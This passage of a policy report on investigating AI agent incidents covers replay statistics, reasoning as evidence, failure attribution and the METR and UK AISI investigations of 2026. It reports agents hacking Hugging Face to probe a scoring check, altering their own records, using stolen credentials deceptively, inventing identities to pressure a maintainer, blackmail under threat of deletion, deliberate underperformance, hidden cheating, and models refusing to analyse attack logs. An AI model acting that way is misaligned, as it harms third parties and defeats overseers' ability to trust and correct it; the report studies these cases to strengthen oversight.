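METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests a narrower early one to establish the basic facts. Someone would also have to choose which incidents to investigate fully, because METR's review of four large developers in May 2026 had already documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions. The health authority's insurer would not need most of this evidence. A regulator deciding whether forty public bodies can keep using the same model would need the evidence in the last two rows of the table, which only the developer holds.

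### The car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe

Public investigators have already worked through these kinds of cause in a finished case. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. A human operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) appeared 20 months later. At the investigators' request, Uber played back the car's sensor and vehicle data, and they built a timeline from it:

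| Seconds before impact | How the software labelled the pedestrian | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
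| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; software suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alert sounds |

The sensors worked, detecting the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. But whenever the software changed its label for her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept treating a person walking steadily across the road as a new object with no history. Its designers had also not planned for pedestrians crossing outside a marked crossing. In the terms of Ezell and colleagues, this was a failure of understanding, not observation. An investigator who wrongly concluded that the car had not seen her would have recommended better sensors.

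The braking rules then removed the last chance to avoid the crash. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it made the software wait one second before acting whenever it detected an emergency. The operator got no warning when that second began. When it ended, avoiding the crash would have taken harder braking than the software's limit of 0.71 g (71% of the acceleration due to gravity), and the design did not allow hard braking merely to soften an impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. The local police calculated that it could have braked at an average of 0.92 g on that road.

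The operator told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's records showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. Police obtained records from streaming companies showing that her account had played a television programme throughout the trip. Video from inside the car showed that she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes and was looking down for about five of the last six seconds.

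Investigators then looked at Uber, which had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. It had cut the crew from two operators to one the previous autumn and rarely checked the videos that would have revealed phone use. It had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during self-driving, because both systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between the two systems' commands. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the company trained its operators to expect people crossing mid-block, so its software engineers could have planned for them too.

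Each of these layers needed a different specialist to interpret it. Poland and Bruce write in *NTSB Investigative Process for Crashes Involving Highly Automated Systems* that the NTSB sets up working groups, each led by one of its own specialists, and completes the factual reports before starting the analysis. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* shows that the Tempe investigation had a separate automation group with its own chairman.

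| Layer | Who could read it in Tempe | Who could read it after an AI agent incident |
|---|---|---|
| Changing labels and predictions | Engineer who knows perception software | Machine-learning engineer who works with agents |
| Suppressed braking | Vehicle-control engineer with the design documents | Software engineer who can trace permissions and scaffolding |
| Inattentive operator | Human-factors specialist, with a video and data expert | Human-factors specialist who can examine the approval screen |
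| Company practices | Specialist in safety management | The same specialist |

The investigators also had evidence about what would have happened if different systems had been running. Volvo, which built the car, simulated its own emergency braking against 20 variations of the pedestrian's walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Uber simulated the crash with software from six months later, which recognised her 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Volvo's simulation assumed perfect sensors, and each company had an interest in the result. In a physical test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, the standard Volvo either missed a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly, which supports Volvo's result.

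The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety practices, the pedestrian's drug-impaired crossing and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. The evidence supports every item but doesn't establish their order. An attentive operator would probably have had time to act, and the car's factory automatic braking would probably also have prevented the death. Asking what would have happened without each factor identifies the causes but doesn't rank them. Someone who read only the first line of the finding would think mostly about the operator's phone use.

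### Running the agent again

The Tempe log was unusually good evidence because it recorded the labels that the car's planning software used. A language model produces no such log, since the steps between its input and output are billions of unlabelled calculations. Investigators often have to use *replay* instead, running the same model again under the same or slightly changed conditions to see whether the behaviour recurs.

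An agent that never misbehaves when rerun may still misbehave fairly often. If it misbehaves with probability *p* in each run, the chance of *n* independent runs without misbehaviour is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For example, if the health authority reruns its agent 60 times and never gets an order for 600 pumps, the true rate could still be as high as 4.9%, or about one in twenty, at 95% confidence, because a rate of 4.9% would produce 60 such runs 5% of the time. When no run shows the misbehaviour, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same upper limit and is easy to do mentally.

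The same formula gives the number of runs needed to catch a rare behaviour. For a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs at least once, (0.99)ⁿ must be 0.05 or less, which takes 299 runs. A behaviour that occurs in 0.1% of runs takes 2,995. If each of the forty public bodies places one order a week, they place 2,080 orders a year, and an error rate of 0.1% would produce about two bad orders annually. Sixty reruns of an agent with that error rate would show no errors 94% of the time.

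A positive result also needs a range. If the agent places the wrong order in 7 of 200 reruns, the observed rate is 3.5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.4% to 7%.

To find a cause, investigators change one condition and compare failure rates. Suppose the agent goes wrong in 7 of 200 runs with the hidden text on the page and in 1 of 200 without it. If the text made no difference, each of the eight wrong orders would be equally likely to fall in either batch, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time. That is suggestive, but a defence lawyer could challenge it. Larger effects are easier to establish. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a 2026 essay on investigating models' motives, cites an experiment by Hopman and colleagues in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 faced deletion in a fictional scenario and blackmailed someone in 86% of runs.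 The rate fell to 18% when the experimenters removed a line from the prompt telling the model to consider what the situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals.

All these calculations assume that the runs are independent. If an engineer fixes the random seed, the number that sets the model's random choices, 60 runs may all be identical. Runs are also not independent if the agent keeps notes between them, because each run then affects the next.

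A larger problem arises when the original conditions no longer exist. At a minimum, replay requires the message history and a copy of the files from that time. Ezell and colleagues add the exact model version, its settings and the scaffolding code. Even these may not be enough if the agent was using live websites. One suggested workaround is to have another language model imitate the websites' responses. The agent can then run again, but the imitated responses are guesses.

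If the supplier has cleaned up its catalogue page and nobody kept a copy, 3,000 perfect reruns on the clean page are no evidence of how the agent responded to Sunday's page. If the agent does go wrong in a reconstruction, that shows it can behave this way, but investigators still have to show that the same thing happened on the night. The model may also treat the reconstruction as a test and behave differently. If the developer has withdrawn the model and will not restore it, investigators cannot rerun it.

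### Written reasoning as evidence of motive

Investigators care about motive because it affects the remedy. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* uses the example of a model that deletes the code monitoring its actions. If the model did so by mistake, perhaps while trying to speed up a program, a simple filter that requires a person to approve deletions should be enough. If it was evading oversight, it would probably get round the filter too. The essay calls a harmful action *misalignment* if the system knowingly violated the user's intent, and a *mistake* if it caused harm without realising. Under California's law, this distinction can also determine whether a developer has to report the incident.

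The chain of thought is the obvious place to look for a system's reasons. Ezell and colleagues cite a test in which an OpenAI agent first wrote down its plan to cheat by skipping the checks on its code. Written reasoning can also reveal explanations that nobody would have thought to test. The 2026 essay argues that even a perfect tool for answering yes-or-no questions about a model would not replace written reasoning, since investigators would still have to know which questions to ask.

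Investigators might easily not know why a system acted as it did. One essay collects ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a more innocent explanation. In one, Anthropic planted fake defamatory stories about itself in a model's search results, and the model reported invented results instead. The model appeared to be deceiving users to protect its maker, but closer examination showed that it was treating the planted stories as an attack, which it had been trained to ignore. In another, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly on a maths test because it read a document about the consequences of a high score as an instruction to underperform.

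The case against relying on written reasoning is also strong. What a model writes can leave out things that shaped its answer, as Gruber and Hilgert noted, and include things that did not. In the blackmail scenario, Macar and colleagues found that the sentences about self-preservation in the models' reasoning, which a prosecutor would have quoted first, had a negligible effect on how often blackmail followed. Training can also make written reasoning less reliable. When OpenAI researchers penalised a model for writing about cheating, it sometimes learned to cheat without writing about it.

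The record of an agent's actions may be false. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that METR found clear evidence of agents faking content in at least 96 transcripts, all from small tests. Investigators therefore need to check a transcript against records that the agent could not reach. In October 2026, METR urged developers to protect their tools for observing agents as security-critical infrastructure.

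Investigators can still use the reasoning as a source of hypotheses, which they then test. The 2026 essay describes such a test on Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model. The researchers gave it a small coding job that it could not submit until it had fixed many errors already in the code. In 13% of runs it broke its instructions and found a way round the errors. Its reasoning often included remarks that fixing them would be a lot of work, which suggested something like laziness.

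If the model used workarounds because of the amount of work, it should have used fewer when there were fewer errors, and the researchers found that it did. When they asked it what someone else should do in the same position, it never advised leaving the errors alone, as it sometimes should have if it had misunderstood the job. They then tested whether it would hide what it had done by letting it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. It was no more likely to choose the narrow review after cheating than after honest work. They concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment. They also acknowledged that the last test could have failed to show concealment for other reasons, such as the model recognising it as a test or finding it confusing.

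That is about the level of certainty to expect. If the pump agent wrote "the catalogue requires orders of 600" in its transcript, that would be a good reason to rerun the agent without the hidden text. On its own, the sentence would be weak evidence of why the agent placed the order, and it should not be recorded as a confession in an official finding.

### Looking inside the model

*Interpretability* researchers try to read a model's internal calculations directly. If their methods worked reliably, investigators would have something closer to the Tempe log. One common tool is a *linear probe*, a simple formula trained to detect one kind of information in the numbers inside a model.

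Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, used probes on seven small models reading transcripts of failed agent runs to find the step where each run went wrong. When asked directly, the 7-billion-parameter version of the Chinese model Qwen picked the right step in at most 14% of the shorter transcripts, while a probe on its internal numbers picked it in 48%. The models apparently held more information about the fault than their answers showed.

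This is encouraging, but the probes examined the model reading the transcript, not the one that had made the mistake. To investigate the pump agent this way, investigators would need access to its model's internals, which only the developer can give if the model is commercial. They would also have to train the probe on examples where the answer was already known, which is easy for "which step was wrong" and hard for "did it intend to deceive". And finding information inside a model does not prove that the information affected its behaviour. One part of a model might drive an action while another part represents disapproval of it, a possibility raised in the 2026 essay. For now, interpretability can support a finding based on replay and records, but it should not be the only evidence for one.

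### Automating the search for the fault

Investigators need a starting point for both replay and probes, but the records can contain thousands of actions, as they did at Hugging Face. Researchers have therefore tried using language models to find the fault, a task they call *automated failure attribution*.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first widely used test, Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, human experts marked the agent responsible and the decisive error, which is the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the task succeed. The best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2%.

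Zheng and colleagues tried newer commercial models on the same dataset in 2026. The short transcripts average 9 steps and the long ones 29. These were the three strongest (% correct):

| Model | Agent, short | Step, short | Agent, long | Step, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65 | 52 | 68 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62 | 46 | 79 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67 | 51 | 82 | 36 |

The improvement since 2025 is large, though the two papers' test conditions differ. The ranking of the models means little, because the percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 short and 28 long transcripts. Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5 on long transcripts is therefore a difference of one transcript. Even the best model still picked the wrong step in most of the long transcripts, and those are very short compared with the Hugging Face break-in.

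Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *AgenTracer*, found that leading reasoning models were generally less than 10% accurate, and trained a small specialist model instead. To get reliable examples, they replayed failed runs with changes to see which change made the run succeed, and planted faults in runs so that they knew the right answer in advance. A public investigator could use both techniques.

*Verifying the Verifiers* describes AutoTriage, a system whose best version could execute code, run tests and examine error logs in a sealed-off copy of the environment. This version reached near-human agreement, scoring 0.833 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. AutoTriage had the easier job of deciding whether the agent or a badly designed task was at fault, so its score does not compare directly with the Who&When results. Weaker models tended to blame the task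 and construct plausible defences of the agent. A public body that used a tool built on such a model without checking it would systematically clear AI systems that were at fault.

These tools could help investigators decide which part of a long transcript to read first, and a person could then test the suspected step by replay. They are better suited to incidents in which an error made a task fail, because the benchmarks test whether a tool can find that error. The pump order had several causes, and one of them, the missing approval step, would not appear in the agent's transcript. In the Hugging Face break-in, the agents carried out many of the damaging steps successfully.

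## What two investigations in 2026 took in people, time and access

Two investigations began within a day of each other in late July 2026. Three outside researchers went to OpenAI's offices to study the agents that had broken into Hugging Face. UK AISI discovered that agents in its own tests had been targeting strangers on the internet, and it had to investigate itself. Both teams published detailed accounts in August, which show roughly what people, time and access this work requires and where it goes wrong.

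### Six days at OpenAI

The team at OpenAI consisted of Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another non-profit. They agreed terms with the company on 29 July and started that evening. Four weeks later, they published METR's 91-page *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI had planned a single visit of two days. It invited the team back twice to fill gaps that the team had pointed out.

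| Visit | Main evidence | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts at first, 285 by the end | Interviewed about eight OpenAI researchers; could not draw confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 transcripts and a full copy of the agents' messages | Worked out when the agents acted; found that most of the attack was missing from the transcripts |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts | Traced nearly all the messages to their authors; worked out how the agents had organised themselves |

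The messages came from the shared software store that the agents had turned into a message board. OpenAI's copy had 1.2 million entries, but the agents had split each of their files into hundreds or thousands of pieces, and the team reduced the total to just over 70,000 messages and files. Over the three visits, the team questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free computing credit, or roughly $22,000 per investigator per day on site.

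The extra visits changed the findings. Until the third visit, the investigators thought that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. It was part of the name of an agent that had been handing out work to hundreds of others. Cotra told the New York Times that it took the team until its last day to understand things such as how the agents organised themselves (*After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, reprinted in The Indian Express).

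The team also found a good way to check whether a company has handed over everything relevant. It had two separate records, the messages and the transcripts, so it could pick messages at random and look in the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. On the second visit it drew 100 messages, of which 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and could match only three of those 15 to a transcript. That suggests the transcripts covered 20% of the attack, though with so few messages the true share could have been between 4% and 48%. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 attack messages and estimated roughly 30%.

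On the third visit, the team sampled another 100 messages and could account for all but one, so the larger set of transcripts was probably missing the authors of less than 5% of the messages. METR estimates that the transcripts covered only a bit over 90% of the agents' activity, because many had short gaps or stopped early.

The team also had to work out when each action happened, because an error of even a few minutes could put two messages in the wrong order and make it look as if an agent had led when it had followed. The transcripts had start and end times but no times for the actions in between, so the team looked for moments when an agent had happened to check the clock and estimated the rest from those. When the team tested this method on about 139,000 known times, the typical error was 12 seconds and the worst was about nine hours. METR also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20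 actions as an independent check.

### The terms of access

OpenAI and the team agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they meant for release?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the test they were taking contribute to their behaviour?

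The first six questions resemble ones that METR had proposed the day before for such investigations. The seventh, which OpenAI added, is a fair question but concerns one test. The scope excluded METR's questions about how training had produced the behaviour, although the answers would bear on OpenAI's other models. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. The team could not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

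The agreed investigation period ran from 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the evidence came from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the scope as 7 to 13 July. Both periods exclude the agents' unauthorised message boards in May and their intrusion into OpenAI's systems after 13 July.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The team's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' written reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 verbatim quotations, so the team paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained and used the main model. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions was lost. The team could read the transcripts only in OpenAI's offices, which made late corrections difficult. In one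 episode, an agent seemed to agree to an experiment that would ruin its chances of passing the test. The team wrote this up after leaving the offices and could not confirm that the experiment went ahead.

The most serious restriction was on access to the main model, an internal research model whose copies made up about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI had since deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The team could read the reasons the model had written before it acted, but could not rerun it under changed conditions to test whether those were its real reasons.

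Even so, the team learned much about why the agents attacked. The Decoder had reported in July, based on OpenAI's account, that the agents wanted to steal the test answers. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to know how the scoring program worked. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they believed the program would reject a correct answer reached by a forbidden route. Hundreds of agents were trying to get around this check, which OpenAI had not set up.

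The evidence for this motive is good but not conclusive. An AI tool sorted the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and marked 97 as interested in the scoring program and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' attempts. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the first for about 60% and the second for 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

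The team was more confident that the agents knew the attack was outside their task. Many wrote this down, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but very few held back. In about 1,300 transcripts, the team found between three and six in which an agent considered alerting a person, but none of those agents tried to.

### AI tools as readers of evidence

Nobody could have read this material in six days. METR describes many of the 1,300 transcripts as millions of tokens long, and a token is about three-quarters of an English word. If the transcripts averaged only one million tokens, they would contain about 975 million words, and a person reading 250 words a minute would need 36 working years to read them.

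The team therefore used OpenAI's public model GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading. OpenAI at first let the team process 40 million tokens a minute, which, on the same assumption, is enough to read everything once in about half an hour. By the third visit the limit was 400 million, which cuts the time to about three minutes. The higher limit mattered because the investigators scanned the full set twelve times, each time for a different kind of behaviour, and then followed up on the results.

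Because the tools worked quickly, human review became the bottleneck. The tools produced well over 1,000 pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow, and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The team never had time to read much of the output from some scans. Errors also went uncorrected for a while. One tool left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

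A subtler problem was that the tools tended to favour the agents. One of the agents had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description. The AI tool that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second tool, which the team used to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because the other agents had approved the plan. Wijk told the New York Times that the analysis was above all "very credulous".

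GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack. METR found no case of the model lying in its analysis but was not confident that it would have noticed one. The analysis may have been honest, but an investigator with a choice would use an analyst that had no part in the attack.

The second problem with the evidence was that the agents had altered some of their own records, and an early AI scan for deception missed the changes.

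Investigators can check an unreliable AI reader by reviewing a random sample of its findings. As with reruns, 60 correct findings out of 60 still allow an error rate of about 5%, or 65 mistakes across 1,300 transcripts. Reviewing findings doesn't show what the tool missed, so someone also has to read transcripts in which it found nothing. Running a second model from a different developer would help, since models with different training are less likely to make the same mistake. Investigators could also mix in transcripts for which they already know the answer.

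All of this takes time, and METR had only six days. It judged that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the tools' errors, but that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in six days without the tools. Chris Painter, METR's president, described the same difficulty in everyday monitoring when he told a US Senate subcommittee in September that agents act so fast and in such volume that people often cannot supervise them in detail, and that companies rely on AI systems to watch other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

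### Was the access too narrow?

Several US politicians objected to the limits on the investigators' access. Representative Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI's chief executive that "six days of supervised access" for hand-picked investigators was not public release, and pointed to possible errors in their AI-assisted analysis, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry with 16 questions for the company. He complained that the investigators could not query the main model and that OpenAI had removed many important details about it, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*. He also accused OpenAI of letting the tests continue although it knew the agents were misbehaving. The investigators could not settle that accusation because their scope did not include what OpenAI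 knew or when.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, which had a staff member on the team, told the New York Times that the investigation covered only a small part of what happened and arguably not the most important part. He thought the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems mattered more for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, rejected trade secrets as a reason for limiting access. She argued that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though the companies that make them also care about their intellectual property.

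METR was much more positive. OpenAI had shared over a thousand transcripts that it attested were unredacted, answered questions while its own investigation was still under way, and supplied more data when asked. OpenAI said it had supported publication and that the collaboration set an important precedent for the industry. It also told the Associated Press that it had carried out an extensive investigation and published a detailed report, according to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*. OpenAI hired advisers for that investigation, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

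The access was eventually good enough for most of the seven questions, but it depended on OpenAI's goodwill. On 3 August the team asked for a broader set of transcripts and offered to go ahead without it if they could explain in the report what was missing. OpenAI accepted the offer, saying the broader set would take substantial extra time to put together. If OpenAI had not changed course after the second visit, the team would have had to publish from transcripts that held about 30% of the attack.

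METR also discloses a conflict of interest, to its credit. It knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders next time, and says this influenced some of its decisions about drafting and redactions, though it stands by its substantive conclusions. Even honest investigators would face this pressure, because they need developers to invite them.

For a regulator, the access would have been too narrow, because the agreement ruled out the questions about training and fixes.

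### A government institute investigates its own tests

UK AISI could start its investigation without anyone's permission. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within minutes, the staff running the test began reviewing the agent's actions. They found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source software project. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute declared an incident, stopped all related tests, cut off internal access to its most capable models and isolated the machines, all within an hour of the alert.

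The response was fast, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July and went undetected for three days. General network monitoring caught it because nobody had built a monitor for the test itself. AISI is now introducing one.

AISI then reviewed all 122 runs of the test, using automated scanning and expert reading. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to persuade a software maintainer to accept its malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no harm from these actions, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

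The institute had advantages that METR lacked. It had run the agents itself, so it could review all the runs without negotiating for them, and it could halt everything at once. Experts can also examine ten bad runs more closely than they can examine 700 attacking agents.

The obvious weakness was that AISI was examining its own mistakes, though it was fairly open about them. Its 35-page technical report gives five possible contributing factors, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. They include the disabled safeguards, the internet access AISI had deliberately allowed, and the lack of any instructions about what the agents must not do online. AISI says it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. An outside investigator would probably also ask who made that decision and whether anyone had objected.

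Another possible explanation was a faulty task description, which in a number of runs led the agent to believe it had no permitted way to succeed. This looks similar to the impossible tasks at OpenAI, and it may well have made misbehaviour more likely. It cannot be the whole explanation, because in some runs the agent misbehaved even though it had the instructions it needed.

AISI has also not settled whether the agents knew they were dealing with real people, and calls the evidence so far mixed. One agent wrote that GitHub, the website hosting the software project, was probably "genuinely real". But it still seems to have concluded that the developers there were part of the test, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

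The institute said it intended METR to carry out an independent review and that the two were still working out its scope. No result seems to have come out by early December 2026. The Decoder notes that METR already works with AISI, so it is not a complete outsider either.

### Comparing the models

AISI tested seven models, and its figures give the following rates:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | Actions |
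|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Mythos 5 looks about seven times as likely to misbehave as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the two models were equally likely to misbehave and every run were independent, a split as uneven as nine runs to one would occur only about 2% of the time. An official could easily take this as strong evidence against Anthropic's model.

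But the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub that offered to collaborate with other agents on the same task and explained how to reuse the accounts and material it had created. Later agents found the messages and reused what it had left. When an agent misbehaves after finding ready-made accounts and instructions, that is weaker evidence of how often the model would misbehave unprompted. AISI describes the 19 actions as a few connected behaviours, most of them from one sustained line of activity.

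If six of the nine Mythos 5 runs that misbehaved did so only because of what an earlier run had left behind, excluding them leaves three of 37 runs, or 8%, compared with one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A difference at least that large would occur by chance more than half the time. The six runs still matter because they show that the behaviour can spread, but they cannot count as six separate pieces of evidence about the model's tendencies.

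The figure of 700 attacking agents at OpenAI should be interpreted with the same care. More than 90% of the agents that had been active on the message board for some hours joined the attack soon after others had started it. To estimate how often a single agent would attack on its own, investigators would have to run the model without the board. Similarly, AISI would have to remove everything earlier runs left online, or give each run a sealed copy of the internet services it needs. If neither is possible, a statistician can group the linked runs and treat each group as one event.

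Even if the runs were independent, they would not show that the five other models are safe. Those models did not misbehave in any of their 44 runs, but their combined rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as 6.6%, above the rate observed for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Computing power and models that do not refuse

METR had the same problem as Hugging Face, whose logs Anthropic's models had largely refused to analyse. Filters meant to stop people using GPT-5.6 Sol for cyberattacks interfered with METR's work until OpenAI provided a version without them, and METR calls that access crucial.

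METR needed the consent of the company it was investigating, whereas Hugging Face switched to a downloadable model, which required no one's permission. A downloadable model may be weaker than the best commercial ones, so a public body should probably arrange access to both. It could sign agreements with at least two developers in advance, so that it never depends on the one under investigation. Containment can also deprive investigators of their tools. AISI was right to cut off access to its most capable models, but an institute that relies on those models to read transcripts needs another way to access the models.

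The bill is large for a small public body, and METR's experience suggests that donated computing is not a secure basis for the work. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for publicly available models in March and used up credit. SC Media's *METR discloses 2 security incidents, including $600,000 model credit theft* (2026) puts the loss at about $600,000 over three weeks, one and a half times what the whole OpenAI investigation used. An unnamed developer had donated the credit. METR did not notice the theft at once because its normal use was so high and the key had no spending limit.

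In May, attackers also probed METR's public systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information in either incident, and it has since hired a security lead and built an isolated environment for its work. An investigating body that holds attack logs, stolen passwords and access to unreleased models will attract similar attacks, so its budget has to cover security staff as well as computing.

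### Who is needed for which task

Few people could do everything these cases required. METR's three investigators relied on OpenAI's staff to collect the data, and AISI combined security staff with experts on the models. The table also includes the earlier cases because the work at OpenAI and AISI began after somebody had identified the agents.

| Task | Skill | Case that showed the need |
|---|---|---|
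| Spot unusual activity and stop the system | Security monitoring, with authority to halt a test | AISI stopped its tests within an hour; OpenAI let its test continue after the alert on 27 June |
| Tell an agent from a person or a script | Malware analysis and experience of watching agents | RubyGems |
| Trace the agent to its operator | Cyber investigation, with a lawyer who can obtain records | Hugging Face, where the attack came through an uninvolved customer's computer |
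| Check that the records are complete | Digital forensics and sampling | METR found that its first transcripts covered a minority of the attack |
| Put the actions in order | Data engineering | OpenAI's transcripts had no times for individual actions |
| Interpret an agent's reasoning and jargon | Research experience with language models | METR misread "PHASEONE" until its third visit |
| Direct AI tools and catch their errors | Machine-learning engineering and auditing | METR's tools played down a deceptive act |
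| Compare rates of misbehaviour | Statistics | AISI's later runs reused material from earlier ones |
| Rerun the model to test a cause | Machine-learning engineering, with access to the model | METR could not query the main model in the attack |
| Examine the decisions of people and managers | Human factors and safety management | The Tempe crash; AISI's decision to leave internet access open |
| Negotiate scope and redactions | Law, with enough technical knowledge to see what is missing | METR's terms at OpenAI |
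| Protect evidence and computing accounts | Security engineering | The theft of METR's credit |

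## Training investigators and the officials who rely on them

Nobody is likely to master all the skills that the OpenAI and UK AISI investigations required, and most people who help produce or use a finding don't need to. A public body can train people to one of three levels.

*Specialists* analyse models, logs and transcripts. Given the pump agent's records, they should be able to put its actions in order, rerun it with and without the hidden text, and work out whether any difference could be due to chance. *Lead investigators* direct the specialists and check their reasoning. They do not need to write code, but they should notice when a set of transcripts leaves out most of an attack, or when one clue has been counted as two. *Officials*, such as regulators, judges, ministers and civil servants, act on the finding. They have to know what it covers, how certain it is and what would follow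 if it were wrong.

Officials usually get the least training, although their mistakes can undo good technical work. Suppose specialists report that the pump agent went wrong in 7 of 200 reruns with the hidden text on the page and in 1 of 200 without it. A minister might conclude that the text was the problem and tell suppliers to check their websites. But if only 2% of catalogue pages contain such text, about 42 of the 2,080 orders that the forty public bodies place each year would come from those pages, and one or two would go wrong. The other 2,038 orders, at a rate of 1 in 200, would produce about ten errors. The text may well have caused the order for 600 pumps, but it would account for only a small part of the future risk.

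One error in 200 runs is also weak evidence of the true error rate on clean pages, which could be low enough to cause less than one bad order a year or high enough to cause more than fifty. The minister doesn't have to do this arithmetic, but should know to ask how the agent behaves on ordinary pages and whether more reruns would establish the error rate.

Services Australia's slow response to OpenAI's email was a failure at this level too, and a course in machine learning would not have prevented it.

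### How air accident investigators learn the job

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, described the usual route into the profession in its *Training Guidelines for Aircraft Accident Investigators* (2003). Recruits already know aviation well, typically as pilots, aeronautical engineers or maintenance engineers. ICAO also wants them to be impartial, persistent and tactful with people who have been through something traumatic. Their training then has four phases:

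1. *Initial training* covers the law, the investigating authority's procedures and the first response to an accident, including how to secure records and samples.
2. *On-the-job training* puts the recruit to work under experienced investigators, sometimes in another country.
3. *A basic course*, preferably within the first year, covers 16 topics, from wreckage and flight recorders to human performance and report writing.
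4. *An advanced course* prepares people to run a major investigation. It includes dealing with the press, working with the police and briefing members of government.

On-the-job training continues for years, and ICAO recommends gaps between courses so that people can absorb what they learned. No investigator can study every aircraft, so one might take a course on one or two large types while a colleague takes a course on others.

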